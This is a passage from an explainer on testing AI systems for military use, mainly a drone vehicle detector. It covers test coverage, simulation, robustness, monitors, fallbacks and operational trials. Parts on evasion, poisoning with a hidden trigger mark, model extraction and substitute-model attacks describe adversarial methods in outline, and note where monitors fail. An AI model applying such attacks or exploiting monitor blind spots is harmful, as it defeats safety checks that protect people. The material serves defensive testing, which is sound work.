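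The simplest measure is the share of values that appear in the test set at least once. *WM-Cov* (2026), on simulated driving, combines it with the share of pairs:

coverage = *α* × (weighted average share of values covered) + (1 − *α*) × (share of pairs covered),

where *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose the detector's test set contains all 81 combinations except the 27 with half netting. It covers all the values of three conditions and two-thirds of the fourth, an average of 92 percent, and 45 of the 54 pairs, or 83 percent. With *α* at one half, coverage is 88 percent. That sounds respectable for a set without a single half-netted lorry, so a tester should ask for the list of gaps along with the score.

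A count of this kind does not distinguish between one picture and a thousand. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier combinatorial work, which reduced the number of scenarios but did not measure how representatively they filled the space. It describes a density-based alternative, which places a small smooth bump at each test example's position in the space of conditions and adds the bumps together. The total is low in thinly tested regions.

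The American manual gives two further examples of measures. One measures how much the test set differs from the training set. The other compares the combinations of features in the test set with those in the real environment. Testers need both, because a test set can be new to the model and still look nothing like the border region.

### Differential, fuzz and regression testing

Labelling is slow, and differential testing reduces the amount needed by comparing two similar programs and treating disagreement as a sign of a fault. Suppose engineers have compressed the detector to fit the drone's computer. Testers run the original and compressed versions on 100,000 unlabelled tiles, and the two disagree on 600. People then look at only those 600. The method can't find a lorry that both versions miss, and two versions with the same training data will miss many of the same lorries, so a detector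 from another supplier makes a better comparison.

Seif and colleagues mention DeepXplore, a differential method that also tries to activate as many of the models' internal units as possible, much as software testers try to run every line of a program. It is far less clear whether testers learn anything about reliability by activating a unit than by running a line of code.

Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. For the detector, a program would alter valid picture files thousands of times, for example by cutting a file in half, changing its stated size, blacking out the frame or giving the drone an altitude of minus 40 metres. The testers would record every crash, freeze and alert on an empty picture. They wouldn't need labels, because the detector should reject all these inputs and keep running. Random changes are a weak substitute for a skilled opponent, who would deliberately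 choose damaging changes.

DeepTest, another method that Seif and colleagues mention, changes the brightness, contrast, position, scale or rotation of real pictures and searches for changes that cause errors. A slightly darker picture of a lorry still shows a lorry, so the original label applies.

Regression testing repeats earlier tests after an update. Paragraph 172 of JSP 936 makes it compulsory when teams retrain a model, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Suppose the old detector found the vehicle in 270 of 300 summer tiles and the version retrained on snow finds it in 258. Because both versions were tested on the same tiles, testers can compare them tile by tile. The new version misses 20 vehicles that the old one found and detects 8 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven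 in the old one's favour would occur less than 2 percent of the time. That is much stronger evidence that the update did harm than the same scores from separate sets of tiles would give, since a drop at least this large would then occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

Comparing results tile by tile is useful even when the score hasn't changed, because the new version may find 15 more lorries but miss 15 ambulances that the old one found. Developers will want to run regression tests every week, and after a year they will have tuned the model to the tiles in those tests, so the tests should not use the independent set.

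### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to photograph. Military testers create them by combining live, virtual and constructive elements. Live means real people using real equipment, virtual means real people using simulated equipment, and constructive means a computer controls both the people and the equipment. For example, a real drone could fly over a range with six real lorries while a computer adds 60 more lorries and an ambulance to the picture on the analyst's screen.

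The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) lists typical uses of simulation in operational testing. A simulation can stand in for enemy equipment that the testers don't have, for friendly forces that are unavailable, and for events that are too large or dangerous to stage. For example, testers can simulate an ambulance driving through an artillery barrage to see how a detector labels it.

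A simulation can be wrong too, so it needs its own tests. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is good enough for one stated use. For operational testing, the process runs roughly like this:

1. At the start, the operational test organisation sets the criteria, including the uncertainty it will accept.
2. The simulation's managers choose which outputs to compare with reality and which conditions to vary.
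3. They predict the results of live tests, and testers run those tests in matching conditions.
4. The managers compare the results and estimate the remaining uncertainty.
5. The test organisation accredits the simulation for the conditions in which it has passed.

Testers must validate a simulation with data that was not used to build it, for the same reason that they must test a model on images it was not trained on. Programmes on the oversight list of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must finish accrediting a simulation before the runs that count towards the evaluation, unless the Director grants a waiver.

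Suppose the criterion for the drone simulation is that its sensitivity figure must be within five percentage points of the real one. The live figures below come from 300 tiles each, and all of them are invented:

| Condition | Simulated | Live | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sun, no netting | 95% | 93% | 2 points (−1 to 5) |
| Low sun, no netting | 92% | 84% | 8 points (4 to 12) |
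| High sun, half netting | 81% | 62% | 19 points (14 to 24) |

The organisation could accredit the simulation only for un-netted vehicles in high sun. Simulating more flights in low sun would make the 92 percent figure more precise, but it would still be about eight points too high. The manual calls this kind of error systematic uncertainty and requires an estimate of it as well as of statistical uncertainty.

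The scarcer the live data, the more valuable a simulation is and the harder it is to validate. The manual allows some extrapolation from physical laws if the managers quantify the uncertainty, but physics does little to predict how a trained detector will respond. The manual also allows them to validate a simulation in parts. Testers could photograph a real ambulance among lorries one day and smoke on another, then check the simulated version of each, but the simulation of both together would still be partly a guess. The manual states that accreditation may be impossible where there are no live data at all.

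Testers can use even an unaccredited simulation to look for faults. If the detector mislabels a simulated ambulance, they can stage that scene on the range and check whether the fault is real. A thousand simulated successes in unvalidated conditions are much weaker evidence about the detector than a fault confirmed on the range.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are computer-generated examples, such as rendered pictures of lorries in snow. They are cheap and come already labelled. The American manual permits them in both the training set and the independent test set, and requires test plans to identify clearly which data are real and which are synthetic.

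The UK Ministry of Defence says in paragraph 163 that teams should validate synthetic data "from the perspective of the AI", because a model can respond to features that a person would not. Suppose the rendering software draws every lorry with slightly sharper edges than its background. The pictures would convince an officer, but a detector trained on them could learn to identify lorries by their sharp edges. It would then do badly with a real camera, which blurs everything equally.

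If the independent test set comes from the same software, it will contain the same sharp edges, and the detector will score very well. This has the same effect as leakage, even though no picture is in both sets. Testers should therefore report the scores on real and synthetic pictures separately and be suspicious of a large difference. They can also photograph some scenes, render the same scenes, and compare the detector's outputs on each pair. They can also train a second model to tell real pictures from rendered ones. If it succeeds easily, the pictures contain differences that the detector could be using too.

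Seif and colleagues compare how models perform on video-game scenes and on thermal footage of fighting in Ukraine. They conclude that testers still need to measure how much a simulation differs from reality and how much that difference affects performance.

Real combat images are becoming easier to obtain. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine has opened its wartime data to British companies through a platform called Avengers AI Labs. This should reduce the need for rendered images of lorries. But if companies can train on all of the data, none of it can serve as an independent test, so somebody would have to set part of it aside before training.

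### The AI Model Arena

Shared test facilities let a government hold one set of secret data and try many suppliers' models on it. The Defence AI Centre, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, announced such a facility in November 2025 and aimed to have it running by March 2026. The centre says in *Launching the AI Model Arena* that the platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, against requirements such as those in JSP 936. The platform was developed with Advai, a British AI company, and a government investment fund.

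The UK Ministry of Defence opened a competition in September 2026 for models that detect military objects from autonomous drones in a swarm. The tender notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, sets out three stages. Suppliers compete with their models on a first dataset until 11 October. The selected suppliers then work with military users on "increasingly representative data" until 30 October, and a third stage follows in early 2027.

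Judging models by their results is a clear improvement on judging written proposals, and using the same data for everyone makes the scores comparable. However, picking a winner from a large field exaggerates the winner's score. If 100 models all had a true sensitivity of 85 percent and chance affected each separately, the best of them would score about 90 percent on 300 tiles. The ministry also promises suppliers feedback so that they can improve their models, but this gradually makes the test data a less reliable measure of performance on new pictures. Testing the finalists again on pictures that no supplier has had feedback on would solve both problems.

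The ministry expects the arena to deliver "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. That seems too optimistic for a platform that tests models, since it can't show whether the drone's camera sends its pictures late or whether an analyst can use the result. The same announcement also describes the arena as a way to select models for more comprehensive testing before deployment, which is more realistic.

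## Testing outside the intended conditions and under attack

A detector can rank first on representative pictures and still fail in fog, over open sea or against an enemy who has studied it. Suppliers tend to report all three problems under "robustness", but each needs a different kind of test. Fog, a worn sensor or a weak signal makes a familiar scene harder to read, so testers measure how quickly performance falls as conditions worsen. Over open sea, a vehicle detector has no useful performance to measure, so testers check whether it detects the change and responds safely. An enemy looks for the inputs that do the most damage, so testers have to look for them too.

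A radio link can fail because a hill blocks it or because someone jams it, and the analyst receives the same broken video either way. But a jammer can choose the moment, such as when a convoy crosses a bridge, so a test that drops frames at random is weak evidence of how a system will perform under jamming.

### Graded corruption tests

In a graded corruption test, testers take labelled pictures, corrupt them by increasing, measured amounts and run the system again at each level. The scenes and labels stay the same, so any drop in performance comes from the corruption. Testers can simulate a weak signal in the same way by deleting 1, 5 and then 20 percent of the frames. An early and influential example of a graded corruption test was ImageNet-C, from 2019, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes as 19 kinds of corruption at five severities each.

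Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added artificial fog at ten densities to video from cameras that watch the sky for drones. They tested two versions of one detector, one trained on clear pictures and the other on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. They scored each version by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed drones, false alarms and how tightly the detector's boxes fit around the drones. The middle column below, calculated from their figures, gives the values a tester would expect after testing only clear air and the thickest fog and drawing a straight line between the two results.

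| Fog density | Clear training | Straight-line guess | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At a fog density of 0.09, the detector trained on clear images scores less than half of what a straight-line estimate predicts. Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that a simple comparison of clear and bad weather underestimates the risk, which seems right. Their test also has a gap, because about a third of the loss occurs between clear weather and the lightest fog they tried.

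To turn such results into a limit on use, testers plot sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, with confidence intervals, against severity. They measure both rates at the cut-off the system will use in service, and express severity in a unit that a crew can measure on the day, such as kilometres of visibility. Then they draw a line at the required sensitivity, here 85 vehicle tiles in 100. The domain should end where the lower end of the sensitivity interval falls below that line or where the false-alarm rate exceeds its limit, whichever comes first.

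The fog densities in the table can't be converted into kilometres, because the fog follows a fixed pattern, thickest in the middle of the picture, regardless of real distances. When the fog was spread evenly, the curve had a similar shape, but the score in the thickest fog was 0.11 instead of 0.02.

Severity numbers from different tests are also hard to compare. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), severity level 3 can mean very different amounts of distortion even within one benchmark, and a detector that handles artificial blur may fail when the camera moves. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, mild "glass blur" reduced performance more than most other corruptions did at high severity.

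### Search drones in the dark

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests three detectors of different design on two collections of aerial search-and-rescue images degraded in nine ways, including smoke, dust, rain, glare and low light. It sets each detector's cut-off on clean images and keeps it fixed, because a rescue team can't re-tune its software in mid-flight.

On one image collection, the detector YOLOv11 found 89 percent of the people in clean pictures, 86 percent in the heaviest rain and 6 percent in the thickest dust. When the light fell to about a twentieth of its original level, roughly a dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone in either collection.

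The zero could have come from a poorly chosen cut-off, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also used a measure that covers every cut-off, and that score collapsed too. They then ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night pictures, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The pictures showed city scenes, unlike the training pictures, so darkness explains only part of that failure.

In low light, the operator also gets no sign that anything is wrong, because a screen without boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has stopped working. The problem is more visible with glare, which raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655.

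The detectors were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Larger models might do better, but size alone doesn't seem to make a model robust. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that six industry-scale vision models were generally not robust to everyday changes such as image compression and altered brightness.

### The winter case

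Suppose that over snow, at the same cut-off, the vehicle detector's sensitivity falls from 90 to 60 percent and its false-alarm rate rises from 2 to 5 percent. A flight still produces 10,000 tiles, 100 of which contain vehicles, and an analyst still needs 30 seconds per alert.

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 60 |
| False alerts | 198 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 31% | 11% |
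| Time to check every alert | 2.4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Vehicle tiles confirmed in the first hour | about 38 | about 13 |

The last row assumes that the analyst takes the alerts in random order. Sensitivity has fallen by a third, but the analyst's results after an hour have fallen by about two-thirds, because false alerts take up most of that hour. A robustness report that gives only sensitivity would leave out the effect of these false alerts.

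Testers could make the winter figures look better by choosing a new cut-off for snow. This is legitimate only if the crew will also change the cut-off when it snows, and in that case the operating instructions and the test should both include the change.

### Training on bad weather

The obvious remedy is to add bad weather to the training pictures. In the fog study, this lowered the clear-air score by about 9 percent but greatly improved the score in moderate fog. However, the developers trained and tested the improved version on the same ten densities of artificial fog, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in other kinds of fog.

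In a harder test, Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors on the two milder levels of low light and tested them on the darkest. The retrained detectors found between 6 and 19 percent of people at that level; they had found none before retraining. One of the three became noticeably worse in 17 of the 24 other conditions. On the real night pictures, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2. An improvement on artificial darkness therefore needs checking on real darkness, and on every other condition in the plan, before anyone relies on it.

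### Detecting that the system has left its domain

The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to show that a system behaves safely on inputs from outside its operational design domain (JSP 936, paragraph 171). A person or an automated check must first recognise that an input is outside the domain.

The simplest method is to measure the condition directly. A drone can carry a light meter, and its clock, altimeter and map already give the values for several conditions in the detector's domain table. This works only for listed conditions. For the rest, engineers add a monitor, a program that scores how closely each input resembles the training data. One type compares the model's internal measurements of a new picture with those of the nearest training pictures.

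Two figures are common for scoring monitors, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines both:

- AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that the monitor ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.
- FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor wrongly accepts when its cut-off lets through 95 percent of familiar ones.

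Some researchers use "false positive" in the opposite sense. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), it means a false alarm on normal data, so a buyer should ask which error the supplier counted. *OOD-RL-Bench* also cautions that AUROC covers all possible cut-offs while a monitor in service uses only one, so a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

At the FPR95 setting, the monitor rejects 5 percent of familiar inputs. If it checks one frame a second, the crew gets about 180 false warnings an hour in perfect weather and will soon switch it off. It might be better to warn only when more than half the frames in the last minute look unfamiliar. That would remove most isolated errors but delay a genuine warning by about half a minute, so testers also have to measure the delay.

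They should also ask what the unfamiliar inputs were. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses a standard test in which the detector receives pictures containing none of the objects it knows, and the monitor judges each box that the detector draws with enough confidence. This is a sensible test for false detections, such as wave crests marked as lorries. It can't reveal that the detector misses objects in the dark, because the monitor has nothing to judge when the detector draws no boxes. Unfamiliar inputs also aren't always dangerous. A new red barn may set off the monitor without affecting the search for lorries.

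### A safe fallback

Paragraph 78 of JSP 936 requires an "appropriate response". *Measuring Robustness*, another training card produced with Dstl, suggests a predefined safe mode or handing the problem to a human operator. In safe mode, the drone could keep recording, stop marking vehicles and label the area "not searched" on the map. The label matters most because it prevents a commander from assuming the road is empty when no vehicles are marked.

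U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 specifies that a weapon's fallback is to end the engagement or ask the operator. The limits that trigger this fallback include relevant environmental ones, so a commander's limit on snow could trigger it, but only if the weapon can detect snow. Asking the operator requires a working communications link. Without one, the weapon can only end the engagement, so testers should cut the link during a simulated engagement and check that the weapon stops.

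A fallback can create its own dangers. A drone that lands whenever it loses its signal may land among the enemy, and an opponent who learns what triggers the fallback can use it to end a search. Tests of the fallback therefore have to include someone trying to trigger it.

### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The risk annex to *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a European Defence Agency white paper by the TAID Working Group, describes three families of attack.

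Evasion means changing an input so that a model in use gets it wrong, for example by putting patterned panels on a lorry. Testers measure how far the model's sensitivity falls when skilled people attempt evasion.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an adversary tampers with the training data or the model itself. A poisoned detector might work normally but fail to detect lorries with a certain mark. Tests that don't include the mark wouldn't reveal the fault, so an excellent score on an independent dataset is weak evidence against poisoning. Much of the protection has to come from controlling the data. JSP 936 requires documented provenance for all training and test data, partly to exclude vulnerabilities introduced by an adversary.

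In model extraction, an opponent copies a model, either by getting hold of it or by sending it many inputs and studying the answers. The working group treats this as one of several "oracle" attacks, along with attempts to reconstruct training data. Testers can measure how closely they can copy the model with a given number of queries. For a drone, the army should probably assume that the enemy will have a copy, since it may recover the model from a wreck. The enemy can then use the copy to practise evading the model without being observed.

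### Robustness within a distance

Mathematicians make one part of the evasion problem precise. Let *F*(*x*) be the detector's answer for tile *x*, either an alert or silence. The detector is robust within a distance *ε* (epsilon) of *x* if *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every altered tile *x*′ that satisfies

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

A common measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In a greyscale tile of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, gives a distance of 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives the same distance.

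Snow that brightens half the pixels by 0.4 gives a distance of about 28, and a panel that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 gives a distance of 10, so a guarantee for *ε* = 1 covers neither change. The guarantee also applies only to images close to the tiles that somebody has checked.

### Attack tests and mathematical proof

In an attack test, the testers search for an *x*′ that changes the model's answer. Finding one proves that the model isn't robust at that tile, but finding none shows only that the attacks they tried failed. The zero-failure formula doesn't help, because it assumes that future inputs will resemble a random sample, and an opponent chooses inputs deliberately.

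Certification provides a mathematical guarantee that no such *x*′ exists. One approach limits the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the model's score can change for each unit of distance. If the score is 0.6 above the cut-off and the constant is 2, no alteration smaller than 0.3 can cancel the alert. Engineers can multiply the constants of a network's layers to get an upper limit for the whole network, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give 1,024, which shrinks the guaranteed distance to 0.0006. Designers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of 1.

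Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. They built models with one to two billion and measured success by certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model's classification is correct and the guarantee holds.

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority answer. A statistical calculation then gives a distance, which is how far the input can change with the majority answer very unlikely to change. With 200 copies of each tile, one flight of 10,000 tiles would need two million runs of the model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that speeds up certification nearly tenfold. The guarantee still covers fewer inputs at longer distances. In the paper's comparison on small photographs, one earlier method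 certified 70 percent of pictures at the shortest distance and 29 percent at six times that distance.

Verification tools can also examine a finished network and try to prove that it is robust around an input or find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this problem as still open despite years of work. The competition's rules allow six hours for a set of problems, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. At that rate, checking the tiles from one flight could take 25 days. Rounding can also make a counterexample very close to the boundary appear or vanish, depending on how a computer does the arithmetic. The organisers reasonably penalise wrong answers heavily, deducting 150 points for each one and awarding 10 for a right answer.

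| Method | What success establishes | Main cost | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack testing | These attacks failed | Skilled people and time | Any model the testers can run |
| Lipschitz certification | No change within *ε* alters the answer | A specially designed model | Now one to two billion parameters |
| Randomized smoothing | The same, with a stated confidence | Many runs per input | Large models, since it needs only their answers |
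| Verification of a finished network | No change within *ε* alters the answer | Minutes or more per input, and the tool may run out of time | Depends heavily on the network and the property |

Attack tests and certificates are most informative together. Suppose the detector is right on 270 of 300 vehicle tiles. Attacks within *ε* change its answer on 54 of those 270, leaving 216, and a certificate proves that no attack within *ε* can change it on 150. The detector is then both right and robust on between 50 and 72 percent of the 300 tiles. This range would narrow if better attacks lowered the upper figure or better proofs raised the lower one.

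A supplier might report the attack result as 80 percent, or 216 of the 270 correct answers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns about this difference in denominators. In its results, measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, partly because the certificate was conservative.

### Testing against an informed opponent

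Attacks designed before a defence was added are a poor test of it. Suppose patterned panels hide 40 lorries in 100 from an AI detector, and the developers add a filter that rejects the pattern. The same panels now hide only 2. Testers who know how the filter works then redesign the pattern, and it hides 35. The army needs the figure for the redesigned pattern, because a capable enemy will redesign the panels too.

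The TAID Working Group lists a defence called gradient masking, in which developers hide the information an attacker would use to find the most damaging change. An opponent may get round this by designing the attack on a substitute model and then using it on the real one. The *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* experiments used such attacks. The working group notes that each defence works against particular classes of attack, none is sufficient alone, and defences can reduce ordinary performance.

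A test that gives testers the model, the filter and plenty of time overstates the danger from opponents who have none of these, such as smugglers with a few tins of paint. The best report gives results for opponents with and without these advantages and specifies what each one knew. Secrecy is still a weak basis for approving a weapon, because the enemy may capture it in its first week of use.

Directive 3000.09 partly accounts for opponents who learn. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if officials expect countermeasures substantially different from those considered in the earlier approval.

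### The technical standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof. Both parts describe methods, so a buyer still has to choose the distance *ε* and the pass mark.

CEN-CENELEC is preparing a European standard on attacks against AI systems to support Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It covers model flaws and the kinds of attack that Article 15 names, and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each. Its testing chapter includes poisoning resistance, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's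 knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

The draft is for high-risk civil systems, but CEN-CENELEC allows its use for others, so an army could require it in a contract. It doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify the choice in the documentation. That flexibility is probably unavoidable while methods are changing so quickly, but two compliant suppliers may have done quite different tests as a result.

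### Can anyone test for unknown conditions?

All these tests start from a list of faults, attacks or conditions such as fog, and the next war may involve something that isn't on the list. *Measuring Robustness* raises this objection and replies that the specifics may be hard to predict but the general uncertainties are clear. For example, testers can expect smoke near a battlefield without knowing what will be burning.

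Testing a detector under one condition can be a poor guide to its performance under another condition of the same class. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that reduced contrast by almost the same amount, yet YOLOv11 found 39 percent of people through the smoke and 6 percent through the dust. Simulated rain barely affected the detectors on one of the two image collections but almost completely stopped them from finding people on the other, possibly because the streaks were much longer relative to the people.

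The reply works better for the fallback, because in many unfamiliar conditions the drone should do the same thing, which is to stop marking vehicles and warn the crew. Testers can check whether it also does this in conditions the developers didn't prepare for. If the developers built the monitor using pictures of snow, haze and dusk, testers can try it on pictures of smoke, floodwater and a cracked lens, and keep those pictures secret. If the monitor misses these conditions, it has learned to recognise little beyond snow, haze and dusk, and the drone should fly only in conditions its crew can check for themselves.

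## Testing the whole system with its users

A monitor that recognises smoke or floodwater doesn't help if the analyst overlooks its warning, and tests on stored pictures can't show whether that will happen. Singh and Szajnfarber argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it works with its operators. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the American think tank CNAS, adds that technical measures may not correlate with operational performance.

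### Accurate models, poor results

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do very well on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs also help people at home. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about a patient with a condition such as gallstones or pneumonia. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

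The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM, and participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group produced 600 answers.

| Who answered | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
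| The models in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participants after the conversation | Less than 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of participants with an LLM. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases. Participants with an LLM did so in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group.

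Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants were also poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, compared with 39 percent of the conditions on participants' final lists.

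The models had an advantage when tested on their own, because they received a complete scenario that doctors had revised, which no real patient supplies. All three models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for today's much stronger ones. But medical knowledge can't make up for a symptom the patient never mentions, so doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for the right diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. It also tests whether newer models ask the key questions before giving advice.

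Bean and colleagues also tried having a second LLM play the patient, which is cheaper than using human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, but their results on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A simulated analyst would probably be equally weak evidence about the drone's real analysts.

Professionals can also gain little from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians scored 76 percent with the LLM and 74 percent without it, while the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Medical students gained much more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*,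 where 77.5 percent of diagnoses were correct with an LLM and 32.4 percent without. A buyer therefore has to measure the benefit with the intended users.

### Planning and running an operational test

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for American operational tests. It defines operational effectiveness as how well "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so testers have to score the drone-equipped unit as a whole.

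Testers take the tasks from the force's plans for how it will fight and from its lists of essential tasks. One task for the drone might be to report a convoy's position within ten minutes of the convoy entering the area, while ambulances and other traffic use the same roads. The equipment has to represent what the army will field, and the test has to include every connected system. The drone therefore sends its pictures over the army's own radios to a working headquarters.

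The instruction requires trained operators. Testers can get typical operators by drawing crews by lot from the units that will receive the drone and giving them only the training that later crews will get. The test crews also need a realistic workload. An analyst whose only job is to watch the detector's list will check it more carefully than one who is ten hours into a shift and also has to answer the radio and write reports.

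An opposing force plays the enemy using nets, decoys and a jammer. Its commander can change tactics if the drone does well. The instruction also requires a congested environment, where other users crowd the radio spectrum, and a constrained one, where regulations limit the available frequencies and airspace.

Each American service has a test agency that reports directly to the service's chief. The agency writes a plan that sets out the test's purpose, schedule, location, people, targets and limitations, as well as what data the agency needs and how it will collect them. For systems on the oversight list of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Director must approve the plan before the test can start. A readiness review checks earlier results, unresolved risks and safety certificates.

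To test the detector, the testers would put a position logger in every vehicle and record the video, the detector's output, the analyst's screen and the radio traffic against a single clock. If the unit missed a convoy, they could tell whether the camera, the detector, the radio link or the analyst had failed. If required data are missing, the test is incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement. The test lead has to record and sign any change to the plan. After the test, the agency and the Director's staff analyse the results separately.

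Finding out in an operational test that analysts can't use the screen is late and expensive. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing therefore treats early tests of human-machine teaming as critical to avoiding costly rework. Five analysts with a mock-up could have found out in a day that the drone's software gave no map positions.

### What the manual adds for AI

Paragraph 3.3 of the US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 adds requirements for judging whether an AI system is effective and suitable. Testers must also evaluate its adherence to the five AI principles, its safety and security, how well people can interpret the model's decisions, and human-machine integration. The manual divides integration into eight subjects but sets no thresholds. The right-hand column below suggests measures for the detector.

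| What testers must evaluate | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| The tasks of the system and its users | A list of every step from picture to report, with what could prevent each |
| Usability | Time and mistakes in passing on one convoy |
| Accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload | Correct and false reports, delay, and alerts per hour before a queue forms |
| Whether users can predict and interpret the system, including outside its limits | How often analysts correctly guess whether it will find a vehicle in a new picture |
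| Confidence between user and system | Share of correct and of wrong alerts that analysts accept |
| Whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react | Share of planted faults they notice, and how quickly |
| Instructions and resources | Whether a crew can fix a common fault using only the manual |
| The human-machine team | The unit's results with and without the detector |

Two of these requirements are weaker than they look. The manual requires an assessment of the "existence of confidence" between user and system, but analysts can be confident in an unreliable detector. It also defines workload as how much work the system can handle, which leaves out the strain on the analyst. Elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so a test plan can cover that strain if its drafters remember to include it.

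### A test with and without the AI

Suppose the drone now carries a thermal camera, and the army wants to know whether the detector helps by day and by night, with and without jamming. A factorial design tests every combination of these factors, which here makes eight. Twenty crews each fly one mission in every combination, in an order drawn by lot, for a total of 160 missions. In the missions without AI, the crews use the same drone, camera and radio but search the video themselves. A mission succeeds if the crew reports the convoy's correct position in time. The results are invented:

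| Conditions | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no jamming | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | +25 points |
| Day, jamming | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | +5 points |
| Night, no jamming | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 | +45 points |
| Night, jamming | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| All missions | 33 of 80 | 48 of 80 | +19 points |

Different comparisons answer different questions:

- *Does the detector help overall?* Yes. Success rises by 19 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 34.
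- *Does jamming reduce the benefit?* Probably. The gain is 35 points without jamming and 2.5 with it. The difference between the gains is 32.5 points, with an interval from 3 to 62.
- *Does the detector help more at night?* The test can't settle this. The gain is 22.5 points at night and 15 by day, but the interval for the difference runs from −22 to 37.
- *Does it help on jammed nights?* The test can't settle this either, since 20 missions on each side leave an interval from −27 to 27.

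A difference between two gains is called an interaction. Its interval is about twice as wide as the one for the overall effect, so measuring it as precisely takes about four times as many missions. These intervals are calculated as if all missions were independent. Comparing each crew with itself would probably narrow them.

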